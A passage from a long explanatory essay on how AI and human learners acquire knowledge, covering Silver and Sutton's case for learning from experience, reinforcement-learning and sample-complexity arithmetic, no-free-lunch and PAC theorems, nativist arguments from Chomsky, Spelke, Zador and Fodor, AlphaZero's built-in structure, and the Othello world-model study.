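In AI, the best-known statement of this view is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton. They argue that human data will run out, because AI developers have already used most of the text that could improve a strong system, or soon will, and because no text contains discoveries that people haven't made yet. They also argue that an AI that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one that had learned 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past both ways of thinking by testing ideas against the world.

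The second reason is weaker for mathematics than for matters of fact. A theorem that nobody has written down may still follow from what people have written, and a good enough reasoner could then derive it. Silver and Sutton's main example is mathematical. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning, using a proof-checking program to verify its steps. It reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof did learn by trial and error, but its trials took place inside a computer, where a program could reliably check the results, and no such program exists for checking claims about livers.

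Silver and Sutton expect AI systems to change in four ways. Language models carry over little between most conversations, whereas the systems they envision would learn from one long stream of experience. A health assistant might follow someone's sleep and heart rate for months and adjust its advice based on the results. Future systems would also act on the world more directly, for example by operating a telescope or a laboratory's robotic arm.

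Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the consequences of a system's actions. At present, an expert often judges an AI's answer before anyone has acted on it. Under their proposal, a system that suggested a cake recipe would be rewarded based on what people thought of the cake, not on an expert's opinion of the recipe. They argue that a system that learns only from experts' approval can't discover a strategy that the experts fail to appreciate. Finally, systems would plan with a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen, including after the system's own actions, and would correct the model whenever its predictions were wrong.

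They think trial and error could also correct a badly chosen reward, since users could show concern before an AI pursuing it did much damage. They admit that this isn't guaranteed to work, and it depends on the early mistakes being small.

### Sutton's case against imitation

Many AI researchers accept that systems must learn from experience but would start with a language model. A model that has learned to imitate people will get some answers right, and trial and error can then improve on them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this argument to Sutton in a September 2025 interview (*Richard Sutton*), and Sutton rejected it.

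Sutton argued that a prior has to be about something that can turn out to be true or false. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that earns the most reward, so a learner can check a hint about which action is right. He said imitation has no such standard, because a model that learns to write what a person would have written has no goal that makes one reply better than another. Without this ground truth, he argued, the model can't have prior knowledge. Patel replied that a language model predicts the next word and learns from its errors. Sutton answered that the next word is the model's own action, and that the model never learns how the world responds to it.

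A training text can contain ground truth, although Sutton is right that it doesn't respond to the model. A laboratory report may give the dose of a drug and then the change in a patient's liver enzymes. A model that learns to predict the second half of such reports is predicting what happened, and the actual results correct it. The model gets no correction about doses that nobody tried, but this is a much narrower objection than Sutton's.

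Sutton's argument is stronger for physical skills. Nobody can give a baby examples of the right muscle movements. In Sequoia's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed, a former student of Sutton's, points out that if he copied every movement Sutton's mouth makes to say "Paris", he would make a different sound, because their bodies differ. A child has to find the right movements by trying, but learns from other people which sound to aim for.

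Sutton drew a different distinction in a 2026 speech, which The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* summarises. He described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, which is Campbell's scheme almost word for word. He said ordinary language models produce variations but can't evaluate them. He counted AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code among systems capable of true discovery, because a proof checker or a failed program run provides the missing evaluation. His view therefore allows systems built on language models to make discoveries, provided something tests their output. He also included AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, an odd choice because it learned mainly from structures that laboratories had already worked out.

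Sutton and Javed also argue from what they call the big world hypothesis. The world contains many minds as complex as the learner's, so no learner can hold an accurate model of all of it. It has to approximate, and keep adjusting the approximation to whatever part of the world it is in. They therefore think AI companies are wrong to rely on synthetic data, meaning training examples that a program generates. Javed says that to train a drone to steer by echoes like a bat, an expert must first understand the problem well enough to generate the right data. The interviewers objected that some self-driving car companies train largely in simulators, which are programs that stand in for the world and return the results of actions. Javed replied that engineers notice when the simulator is wrong and fix it, so people are doing the learning that he wants the machine to do. That seems fair, but the example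 also shows that a few engineers can learn from the real world for a whole fleet of cars.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton each have a new company. Silver launched Ineffable Intelligence in London in early 2026. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, Europe's largest ever seed round. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* (Huang and Lin) explains why the venture capital firm Sequoia invested. Silver wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything for itself, from basic movements to major intellectual breakthroughs. It would learn without pre-training or imitation, from its own actions "in a world built to teach it".

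Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton announced Oak Lab, his company with Javed, in July and called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". The founders want an AI that never stops learning. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on something new loses what it learned before. They plan to give every connection its own learned rate of change, so that most connections barely move with each new example. They also plan to keep adding new units with random settings and let further training determine which are useful. They hope to run a trillion connections on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed admits that this is impossible with today's memory chips but thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years.

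The two plans differ in an important way if Silver's purpose-built world is a simulation, as the description suggests. By Sutton and Javed's reasoning, a simulation will be far smaller than the real world, so a superlearner could master it while still knowing little about ours.

### How a machine learns by trial and error

Suppose an AI uses reinforcement learning to choose each morning between two repairs for the factory machine that keeps stalling. If the machine runs all day, the AI gets a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. For each repair it keeps an estimate, Q, of the average reward, and after each try it compares the reward with the estimate and updates:

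new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves. If Q is 0.5 and α is 0.1, a success raises Q to 0.55, and a failure the next day lowers it to 0.495.

Often the reward comes long after the actions that earned it. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed, deals with this through a value function, V, which predicts the total reward still to come from a given situation:

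new V(now) = old V(now) + α × (reward + γ × V(next) − old V(now))

Here γ is a number up to 1, and the lower it is, the less later rewards count. Sutton's example is chess. Say a program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, takes a piece, and then raises its estimate to 0.7. The game isn't over, so there is no reward yet, but with γ at 1 the prediction error is 0.2. The program can immediately become more likely to make that capture in similar positions. If α is 0.1, it also raises the value of the earlier position to 0.52.

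Sutton's standard design combines the value function with a policy that chooses actions, a perception system that works out what situation the learner is in, and a world model. Patel wondered whether a single reward number could carry enough information for someone to learn a whole job. Sutton answered that the learner also builds its world model from everything it observes, and that the reward is a small part of that.

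The learner must also balance exploiting (choosing what has worked best so far) against exploring (trying something else in case it is better). Suppose repair A works on 50% of days and repair B on 60%, and the AI tries each once, then always picks the one with the higher average. There is a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4) that A works on its first day and B fails. B's average is then zero and A's stays above zero, so the AI never tries B again. To prevent this, programmers can make the AI choose at random on, say, one day in twenty. They can also raise its estimates for options it has seldom tried, by an amount that shrinks as it tries them.

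### The price of finding out

Even when an AI explores sensibly, it may need a great many tries to see a modest difference. Suppose its operators want a test with 5% significance, meaning that if the repairs were equally good, the test would wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the real difference between 50% and 60%. The standard formula for the number of tries of each repair is

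n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. At one try a day, 385 tries of each repair would take more than two years. If B worked on only 51% of days, the AI would need about 39,000 tries of each.

Trial and error is even slower when success requires a long sequence of actions. A lock might open only after the right series of 20 presses on two buttons, with no sign of progress before that. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible series, and each failure rules out just one. If all are equally likely, even a perfect reasoner will need about 524,000 tries on average. At ten seconds a try, that would take two months without a break. If the series were 30 presses long, it would take about 170 years at the same ten seconds a try.

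Some attempts also do damage. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, reports a discussion of whether an AI could learn to steer the proton beam at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which a person does now. The physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad pointed out that one mistake could send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Her colleague Kyle Cranmer said that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are quick and almost free, which experiments on physical systems never are. Silver, who was on the same panel, agreed that it should be used where an AI can learn from small mistakes how to avoid big ones.

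In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that a learner cannot do well across all possible success rates without sometimes choosing the worse option. Over a long run of T tries, any such learner must choose the worse option at least about ln(T) ÷ D times, where D measures how easily the two options can be told apart by their results. For success rates of 50% and 60%, D is about 0.02, so in a million tries the learner must choose the worse option nearly 700 times. That is a small fraction of a million, but it is a lot for a learner that can make only a thousand tries.

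Suppose a task has many steps, with S situations and A possible actions in each, and the learner has to get within ε of the best achievable reward. In the worst case, the number of attempts it needs grows at least in proportion to S × A ÷ ε², so halving ε quadruples this minimum. If the learner at the lock can see only its own presses, each different series of presses is a separate situation, and S is in the millions.

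These bounds apply to learners that must handle every problem of a given kind. A learner can do better if its problem is easier or it already knows something. If the lock clicked after each correct press, 21 tries would always be enough, since each failure would reveal at least one more press. Watching somebody else open the lock once would also be enough. If the AI knew that one repair works on 60% of days and the other on 50%, but not which is which, the number of tries it wasted on the worse one would stop growing. The right kind of similarity between situations also helps, because one try then provides evidence about many cases. However, Yuanhao Wang, Ruosong Wang and Sham Kakade proved in 2021 that a learner may still need exponentially many tries even when the value of every action is a simple weighted sum of features it can see.

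### Where the guidance comes from

The lock illustrates the main objection to Campbell. If search were really blind, people would never have found anything that takes many correct steps, and yet they have built rockets. Chemists don't pick molecules at random, and a burglar tries birthdays first. Simonton acknowledges that many of the theory's opponents think creative people's guesses are guided, and he replies that guidance comes in degrees. He scores how "sighted" a guess is by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1:

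s = p × u × v

Here p is the probability that the idea comes to mind, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how well the person knew its usefulness in advance. If all three are 1, the guess is fully sighted, and the person learns nothing by trying it. A useful idea with a u of 1, and with p and v both at 0.5, scores 0.25. The formula sensibly reflects the fact that nobody can discover what they already know. But it gives every failed idea a score of zero, because u is zero, so an expert's reasonable mistake scores the same as a random guess.

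The psychological evidence is weak too. Simonton once used the theory to predict that a creator's success rate doesn't depend on how many works they produce. Several studies have challenged this prediction, and he now says he stretched a theory about trials in a person's thinking to cover finished works.

Campbell answered the objection by saying that guidance is real but comes from earlier trial and error. The burglar tries birthdays because they have worked for burglars before. Sutton says much the same about machines in his interview with Sequoia, describing whatever a mind has already learned as its prior knowledge for what it learns next. He sees no reason in principle for prior knowledge and learning to conflict, but he thinks researchers who valued human knowledge have neglected learning in practice.

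A little guidance can greatly reduce the number of tries a learner needs. Suppose a learner at the 20-press lock has a 90% chance of getting each press right, instead of 50%. Its chance of opening the lock on each try is then 0.9^20, or about 12%, so it needs about eight tries on average instead of hundreds of thousands. This is the case for starting with a language model. Sutton's point about ground truth doesn't weaken it, because the learner can test the guidance by trying the lock.

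But wrong guidance can greatly increase the number of tries needed. If the same learner gives the correct button only a 0.1% chance at one of the 20 presses, and doesn't revise this after failing, the average rises from eight tries to about 7,400. Silver and Sutton raise a similar concern, writing that strong priors from human data have reduced AI systems' reliance on exploration.

Some evidence suggests that imitation narrows the search. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models without a separate reasoning stage produced a narrow cluster of similar ideas, while reasoning models ranged more widely. None of the models spontaneously suggested that an effect might not exist, which human researchers do more freely. Reasoning models generally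 get extra training by reinforcement learning, so the result fits Silver and Sutton's view. But they also spend more computation on each answer, which could explain the wider range.

Campbell's reply explains how guidance first arose, but it doesn't follow that every new learner has to acquire its own by trial and error. Animals took hundreds of millions of years to evolve good eyes, and their descendants are now born with them. Sutton expects something similar for machines. He told Patel that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, but engineers could let one AI do this and then copy what it learned into the next. He thinks such copying would matter much more than learning from people. The copy would start with knowledge it had never gained by trying anything.

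## The view that a learner must start with built-in structure

An AI copied from an experienced one, as Sutton imagines, would start with a great deal already in place. Nativists about machines think every successful learner must start with some built-in structure. They offer a mathematical argument and a biological one. The mathematical argument is hard to fault but proves less than people often suppose. The biological argument is meant to support a stronger conclusion, but it relies on messier evidence.

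### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved the results now called the no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with an example. Someone eats a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and tries to predict, from the earlier bowls alone, whether the next will be tasty. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty bowls. Any prediction rule makes no mistakes in one of these sequences, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over all eight, expecting more of the same therefore does no better than expecting a change.

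The same counting works for larger problems. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, imagine an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. A learner has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and must predict the output for 0. Most people would say 0. But sixteen inputs remain unseen and each could have any of 19 outputs, so 19^16 functions fit the data, or about 288 quintillion. Exactly one in nineteen of these functions gives 0 for 0, and the same share gives 9. One function that gives 9 is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), if the numbers wrap round from 18 to 0.

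If there are n inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen m of the inputs, then k^(n−m) functions fit the examples. For any unseen input, k^(n−m−1) of those functions give each possible output. A learner whose prior treats all functions as equally likely therefore gives each output a probability of 1/k, however many examples it has seen.

The argument depends on a prior that treats all functions as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming the past is no guide to the future, so it's hardly surprising that learning then fails. The assumption also fits real data badly. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) shows that any program can shorten at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings of a given length by k bits. For ten bits that is at most one string in 512, yet almost any text file will shrink by far more.

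Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the equal weighting as a mathematical tool, not a claim about the real world. His favourite example is cross-validation, in which a scientist tests several learning methods on data they weren't trained on and keeps the best. The theorems imply that, averaged equally over all possible worlds, a scientist who kept the worst method would do just as well. Anyone who prefers cross-validation is therefore assuming something about the world, and Wolpert thinks nobody has managed to write that assumption down.

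Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must also justify averaging over all possible worlds. They keep the weaker conclusion, which seems right, that any fixed rule for turning data into predictions does badly in some situation where another rule does well.

Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model of evolution to argue that experience can sharpen preferences only if the learner already has some. Each creature computes a random function, and a daily test kills every creature that gives the wrong answer. After three days, the survivors have all given three correct answers. But if the first population contained every function equally, only one survivor in nineteen will pass on the fourth day, the same as by chance. They suggest that real evolution avoided this problem because simple chemical machinery computes simple functions more often than complicated ones.

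### How many examples a restricted learner needs

Learning becomes possible once the learner rules some functions out. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a standard of success that allows for bad luck and small errors, known as "probably approximately correct" learning. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets out its basic result. Suppose the learner considers |H| hypotheses, one of which is true, and its examples are independent random draws from the same source as the cases it will face later. If it picks any hypothesis that fits

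m = (1/e) × (ln|H| + ln(1/d))

examples, then its error rate will be at most e, with a probability of at least 1 − d.

Aaronson (2011) gives the short proof in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. A hypothesis with an error rate above e has less than a 1 − e chance of fitting each example, and so less than a (1 − e)^m chance of fitting all m examples. There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that at least one of them fits all m examples is below |H| × (1 − e)^m. The formula gives an m large enough to make this bound less than d.

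Suppose a chemist describes drugs by 20 yes-or-no properties and wants to know which ones damage the liver. If the true rule is a simple conjunction, it might be that a drug does damage when it is fat-soluble, contains chlorine and does not leave through the kidneys. A conjunction can require each property, forbid it or ignore it, so there are 3^20 possible rules, about 3.5 billion. With a tolerated error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure,

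m = 10 × (21.97 + 3.00) ≈ 250

so 250 drugs are enough to deal with 3.5 billion hypotheses. The search is easy too. The learner starts with all 40 possible conditions and crosses out each one that some harmful drug fails to meet.

Now suppose the chemist doesn't rule anything out. Twenty properties can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and a rule can label each combination harmful or harmless, so there are 2^1,048,576 rules. The formula now gives about 7.3 million examples, seven times as many as there are combinations. That many examples would be enough, but a learner might manage with fewer. By the counting argument, if every rule is equally likely, the learner will be wrong about half the combinations it hasn't seen. To get 90% of all combinations right on average, it must therefore have seen and memorized the labels of four-fifths of them, or about 839,000.

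So a learner needs some restriction, or at least a preference, but it doesn't have to be knowledge about livers. Suppose the chemist considers every rule that can be written as a program of up to 1,000 bits. There are fewer than 2^1001 of these, so by the formula the chemist needs about 7,000 examples. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* reaches the same conclusion, that a preference for simple rules is enough when the data are simple. Nativists can't use these theorems to show that learners need innate knowledge of objects or grammar.

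Limits on computation give some support to the view that a learner must start with built-in structure. Servedio notes that a learner needs relatively few examples to pin down any function that a modest-sized circuit can compute, but may have no practical way to find a circuit that fits them. Michael Kearns and Valiant showed that a fast general method for some problems of this kind would break widely used codes. Knowledge of the subject can therefore spare a learner an impractical search even when it has plenty of data.

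The result also requires later cases to come from the same source as the examples. Aaronson considers this its most serious drawback, because the result then describes a student who crams from last year's exam, not an Einstein who predicts things unlike anything yet observed. If chemists design a new drug to be unlike the old ones, it isn't a random draw from them, so 250 examples of old drugs guarantee nothing about it.

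### Chomsky's child and Gold's teacher

Noam Chomsky made the most famous argument for a more specific kind of innate knowledge, based on what he called the poverty of the stimulus. To turn "The man is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. From short sentences like this, a child might conclude either that the rule is to move the first "is" or that it is to move the "is" of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The man who is tall is hungry", where moving the first "is" produces the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is hungry?" Chomsky claimed that children hardly ever hear a sentence that would show which rule is right, but choose the right one anyway. He inferred that they are born expecting grammatical rules to depend on how words form phrases rather than on word order.

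Children do seem to behave as he said. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got thirty children aged three to five to ask questions of this type, and the children made plenty of mistakes but never that one. The claim about what children hear is less certain. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz argued in 2002 that the sentences that would show children the right rule are much more common than Chomsky had supposed, and others replied that they are still too rare to rely on. Even if children never heard such sentences, some general preference might favour the right rule, which is one reason people now argue about what language models learn from text. Marcus points to deaf children who had even less input and invented a language with no direct model to copy.

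People often cite a theorem by E. Mark Gold in support of Chomsky. In 1967 Gold imagined a learner that hears an endless list of sentences from a language. Every sentence in the language eventually appears, and nobody tells the learner that a sentence is wrong. The learner guesses a grammar after each sentence. To succeed, it must eventually settle for good on an exactly correct grammar, for every language in some class and every possible order of sentences. Gold proved that no learner can do this if the class contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language.

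The proof uses a teacher who plays against the learner. The teacher repeats "ha" until the learner guesses that "ha" is the only sentence, which it must eventually do if it can learn that language. The teacher then adds "ha ha" and repeats both until the learner guesses that there are exactly two sentences, then adds "ha ha ha", and so on. The learner keeps changing its guess forever, so it never settles on the infinite language in which any number of "ha"s is a sentence, even though it hears every sentence of that language and no others.

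Gold's assumptions don't match how children learn, since parents don't choose their words to defeat their children and two speakers of English don't need exactly the same grammar. Changing those assumptions changes the result. Gold himself showed that a learner could master far larger classes of languages if someone labelled strings as right or wrong. In 1969 James Horning showed that for one important family of grammars, correct sentences alone are enough if they arrive at random, with probabilities set by the grammar. Gold's theorem is best read as another proof that a learner needs some restriction, either on the languages it considers or on the way it hears them, but it gives no reason to think that the restriction is specific to language.

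### What infants expect

Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist, argues that infants have "core knowledge", a few early systems that each deal with one subject. In an email that Marcus quotes, she counts at least six. They cover objects and their motions, agents and their goals, social beings, approximate number, the geometry of places, and the shapes we use to recognise things. She doubts there are many more, because a baby with too many systems would have trouble working out which one to use.

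Babies can't answer questions, so psychologists time how long they look at things. *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* describes a typical experiment by Guajardo and Woodward. Twelve-month-olds watched a woman repeatedly reach for a teddy bear instead of a ball until they lost interest. The experimenters then swapped the toys, and the woman reached sometimes for the bear and sometimes for the ball. The infants looked longer when she reached for the ball, even though it was now where the bear had been. The researchers concluded that the infants had expected her to keep wanting the bear. In later experiments, infants who had first seen the bear on its own didn't form this expectation, so it didn't come just from linking the woman with the bear.

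That is good evidence that one-year-olds understand something about goals, but poor evidence that the understanding is innate, because they have had a year to watch people pick things up. Evidence from younger babies would be stronger, but it is disputed too. *Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* argues that infants' knowledge that hidden objects still exist isn't innate, because they acquire it at around five months. That doesn't settle the question, because innate traits can also appear after birth, as teeth do.

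Some of the best-known results have also been hard to repeat. In 1992 Karen Wynn reported that five-month-olds looked longer when one doll was added to another behind a screen and only one was revealed, as if they could add. Wakeley, Rivera and Langer failed in three attempts to reproduce her findings on addition and subtraction, though they and Wynn disagreed about whether the procedures matched. In a 2007 study, babies chose between a puppet that had helped another up a hill and one that had pushed it down. All twelve six-month-olds and fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds chose the helper. When 37 laboratories repeated the test on more than 500 infants, about half chose the helper, as would be expected by chance. This result weakens the claim about social beings much more than the claim about objects, which rests on more experiments.

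### Newborn animals and the size of the genome

Experimenters can control what a newborn animal experiences. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) gives examples of innate abilities. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and a pup raised by foster parents of the other species still digs like its biological parents. The first time young rats explore outside the nest, they form a map of the space in cells that fire at particular places. The mapping system is innate, and each rat fills in its own map by exploring.

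Zador argues that evolution favours animals that work well from the start. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, and a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will live to breed. Learning is more useful where conditions change within a lifetime. An animal that eats fruit can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the good trees are this year.

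He then asks how much the genome could hold. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or a little under a gigabyte. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections apiece. To name the target of one connection takes 37 bits, since 2^37 is a little over 100 billion, so a complete wiring list would need

10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

Specifying every connection in a human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. (Zador says at least a million times, slightly more than his own figures give.) The genome of a worm with 302 neurons could specify each connection, but a mammal's must instead contain rules for growing a brain. For example, a single instruction to connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours would lay out a grid of any size.

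The calculation rules out one crude form of nativism, but it doesn't show how much the rules contain. A gigabyte has room for a great many rules, yet experience could equally well supply most of the detail. Zador bases his claim that the rules matter more than learning on the evidence from animals.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They took a network with about 600,000 connections that recognizes handwritten digits, and trained a second network, the "genome", to generate those connections. With a genome 322 times smaller than the full network, a newly generated network recognized 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 10% for a network with random connections and 98% for a fully trained one. With a genome 1,038 times smaller, it recognized 79%.

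So a short set of rules can encode a skill. Shuvaev and colleagues had hoped that compressing the skill into a small genome would also produce a better learner, but in a test on colour photographs the network started with more skill and then improved at the usual rate. The digit-reading network learned to recognise pictures of clothes slightly more slowly than a network that started from scratch, as though it first had to forget the digits. A network that inherited only its first layers from the photograph task did benefit when it was trained on house numbers, but one that inherited its last layers did worse than a network that started from scratch. Inherited structure seems to help with new tasks when it is general and hinder learning when it is too specific.

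### Fodor and the innate carburettor

The philosopher Jerry Fodor took nativism further than almost anyone, arguing that nearly every concept we have a single word for is innate, including CARBURETTOR. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) traces the argument through three of his books and essays. Fodor held that learning a concept consists of forming a hypothesis about what it means and testing it. But to form the hypothesis that certain things are carburettors, a learner must already be able to think of carburettors. Testing can change what the learner believes about the concept, but it can't supply the concept. The only alternative would be to build new concepts from old ones, as PURPLE ACCORDION is built from PURPLE and ACCORDION, and Fodor thought that nearly all attempts to define ordinary words this way had failed. Experience might still trigger a dormant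 concept, as a blow on the head might, but he didn't count that as learning.

Fodor admitted in 1981 that he wasn't convinced himself. Hilary Putnam objected that evolution couldn't have prepared us for every future invention. That is surely true, but it doesn't identify the faulty step in the argument.

Rule and Piantadosi find three problems with Fodor's argument. One is his assumption that a new basic concept would let the mind express something it couldn't express before. Some very simple systems can already express every possible computation, given enough time and memory. If minds are like that, new concepts can't add to what they can express in principle, but they can help minds work within limited memory. Suppose a mind can combine only five symbols at once and a concept needs six. If it learns two groups of three and names each group, it can hold the concept as two symbols and think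 something it couldn't think before.

Fodor also assumed that a concept without a definition has no parts. But CARBURETTOR may be made of computations that aren't concepts, just as a letter in a computer file is made of bits rather than other letters.

Their best point is that possessing a concept is a matter of degree. They compare word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. With an ordinary keyboard, the typist has to supply practically all of it. If the program has one button for each of the 19 chapters, the user only has to press them in the right order, which takes about 57 bits, so nearly the whole book must be inside the program. With a button for each of the 4,850 sentences, the order takes about 52,400 bits. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316, because they used natural logarithms for this one figure.) They measure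 possession as

T − R

where T is the total information in the concept and R is the part the learner must still get from outside. The sentence program has about 91% of *The Hobbit*, and the plain keyboard has next to none of it, although both can produce every word.

On this measure, a learner can be able to represent a concept without already having it. Fodor is still right that a learner needs some starting language in which to frame its hypotheses, just as the word processor needs a keyboard, but that language needn't contain anything about carburettors.

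### What DeepMind built into AlphaZero

Marcus applies the argument to AI by examining DeepMind's game-playing programs. In 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo Zero, starting as a blank slate, had mastered the board game Go "without human knowledge", and its successor AlphaZero soon did the same for chess and the Japanese game shogi. Marcus agrees that the results were remarkable but disputes the description. He treats a mind as the product of innate algorithms, innate formats for representing things, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost none of the first three.

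DeepMind's programs started with a good deal of built-in structure. The programmers supplied the rules, the layout of the board and what Marcus considers the most important part, tree search, a procedure for looking ahead through moves and replies. The programs didn't discover tree search by playing. For Go, the programmers added a step that used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board gives an equivalent position. They left this step out for chess, where pawns move in only one direction, and Marcus takes that choice as a sign that they drew on human knowledge. Many of the people who built AlphaGo Zero also knew Go well, and one was a former European champion.

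Marcus also points to convolution, which makes a network treat every patch of a board alike. A Go board has 361 points, so a layer that linked every point to every point would have 361 × 361 = 130,321 connections to adjust. A convolutional layer that covers patches of three points by three has nine, which it reuses all over the board. In Marcus's terms this is an innate prior, even though it contains no facts about Go. The assumption that all patches are alike is slightly wrong, since stones near the edge behave differently, but it's right often enough to save a great deal of practice.

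The audit shows that these systems weren't blank slates, but it is less clear that they needed everything they were given. Marcus notes that DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had no built-in rules or tree search. He supposes that it would have failed at Go, but he had no test to cite. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero without having the rules programmed into its look-ahead, though it kept the tree search.

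Marcus's list of what AI might need has ten items, including objects, causality, places and paths, and the difference between a kind of thing and a particular example of it. Yann LeCun, who did much to develop convolution, told him in a 2017 debate that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus replies by citing LeCun's own 1989 paper, which defended convolution on the ground that networks generalise better with more built-in knowledge of the task. Marcus admits that his case for innate structure is weaker than his criticism of DeepMind, because nobody had systematically tested which kinds of innate knowledge help across many tasks.

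Since then, as Ebtekar and colleagues observe, convolutional networks have largely given way to designs with even less built-in structure. This counts against the assumption that machines will need more specific innate knowledge as their tasks get broader, though it doesn't refute Marcus, because the newer designs still have biases of their own. Where examples are plentiful, a learner can learn for itself what an engineer might have built in. Marcus's case is strongest where examples are harder to get because each mistake does serious harm. A baby ibex on a cliff can't learn to walk by trial and error, because a fall could kill it, and he thinks a robot might likewise do better to leave the factory already able to walk.

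## The view that experience can be inherited from records

An ibex can inherit its sure footing only through its genes, but by listening and reading, people can also inherit what others have learned. Hardly anyone has checked for themselves that arsenic is poisonous or that the Earth goes round the Sun. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) suggest that this ability to learn from others' experience may be the secret of our species' success.

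Much of the AI industry is betting that machines can do the same. A model trained on text, code and video takes in the results of a vast number of past experiments without running any. A pharmacology paper may report ten years of dosing in ten pages, and people on programming forums describe the fixes they tried and whether they worked. This view is compatible with Campbell's claim that all knowledge comes from trial and error, as long as the trials can be someone else's. It also requires less of the learner than Yudkowsky's webcam example does, because records contain people's conclusions as well as their observations. A model can learn general relativity from a textbook instead of inferring it from a falling apple.

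### Learning a board from a list of moves

A language model learns from records by guessing how they continue. In training, it reads the start of a text and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, its error, or loss, is

loss = −log₂(p)

so a probability of 1/2 costs it one bit and a probability of 1/8 costs three. The training program then adjusts the model's connections to reduce the loss. Critics have argued that this can only teach a model which words tend to follow which. Supporters reply that the best way to predict a text is often to keep track of whatever the text is about.

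*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the middle. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The researchers generated 20 million games of random legal moves and wrote each one as a list of squares. They trained a small language model on these lists alone, without the rules, a picture of the board or any information about which squares are adjacent, such as B4 and C4.

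Suppose 16 of the empty squares touch a disc, at a side or a corner, and eight of them are legal moves. A model that tracks only which squares are taken can rule out the empty squares that touch no disc. If it treats the other 16 as equally likely, it gives each a probability of 1/16, for a loss of 4 bits. A model that also tracks the colour of every disc can give each legal move a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 3 bits. Tracking the colours therefore lowers the loss on this move by one bit, even though the lists don't record colours.

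After training, the model's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. On games it had never seen, that copy's top choice was illegal 0.02% of the time.

They then looked for a representation of the board inside the model. They trained probes, which are small programs that read a fact from a network's internal activity, to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe misclassified at least 25% on an untrained network.

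A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information it finds. So the researchers altered the model's activity partway through its calculation until the probe's output showed that one square had changed, then let the model finish. They compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. In 1,000 test positions, it made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. They repeated this with 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where the model can't have been recalling what usually comes next. The average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

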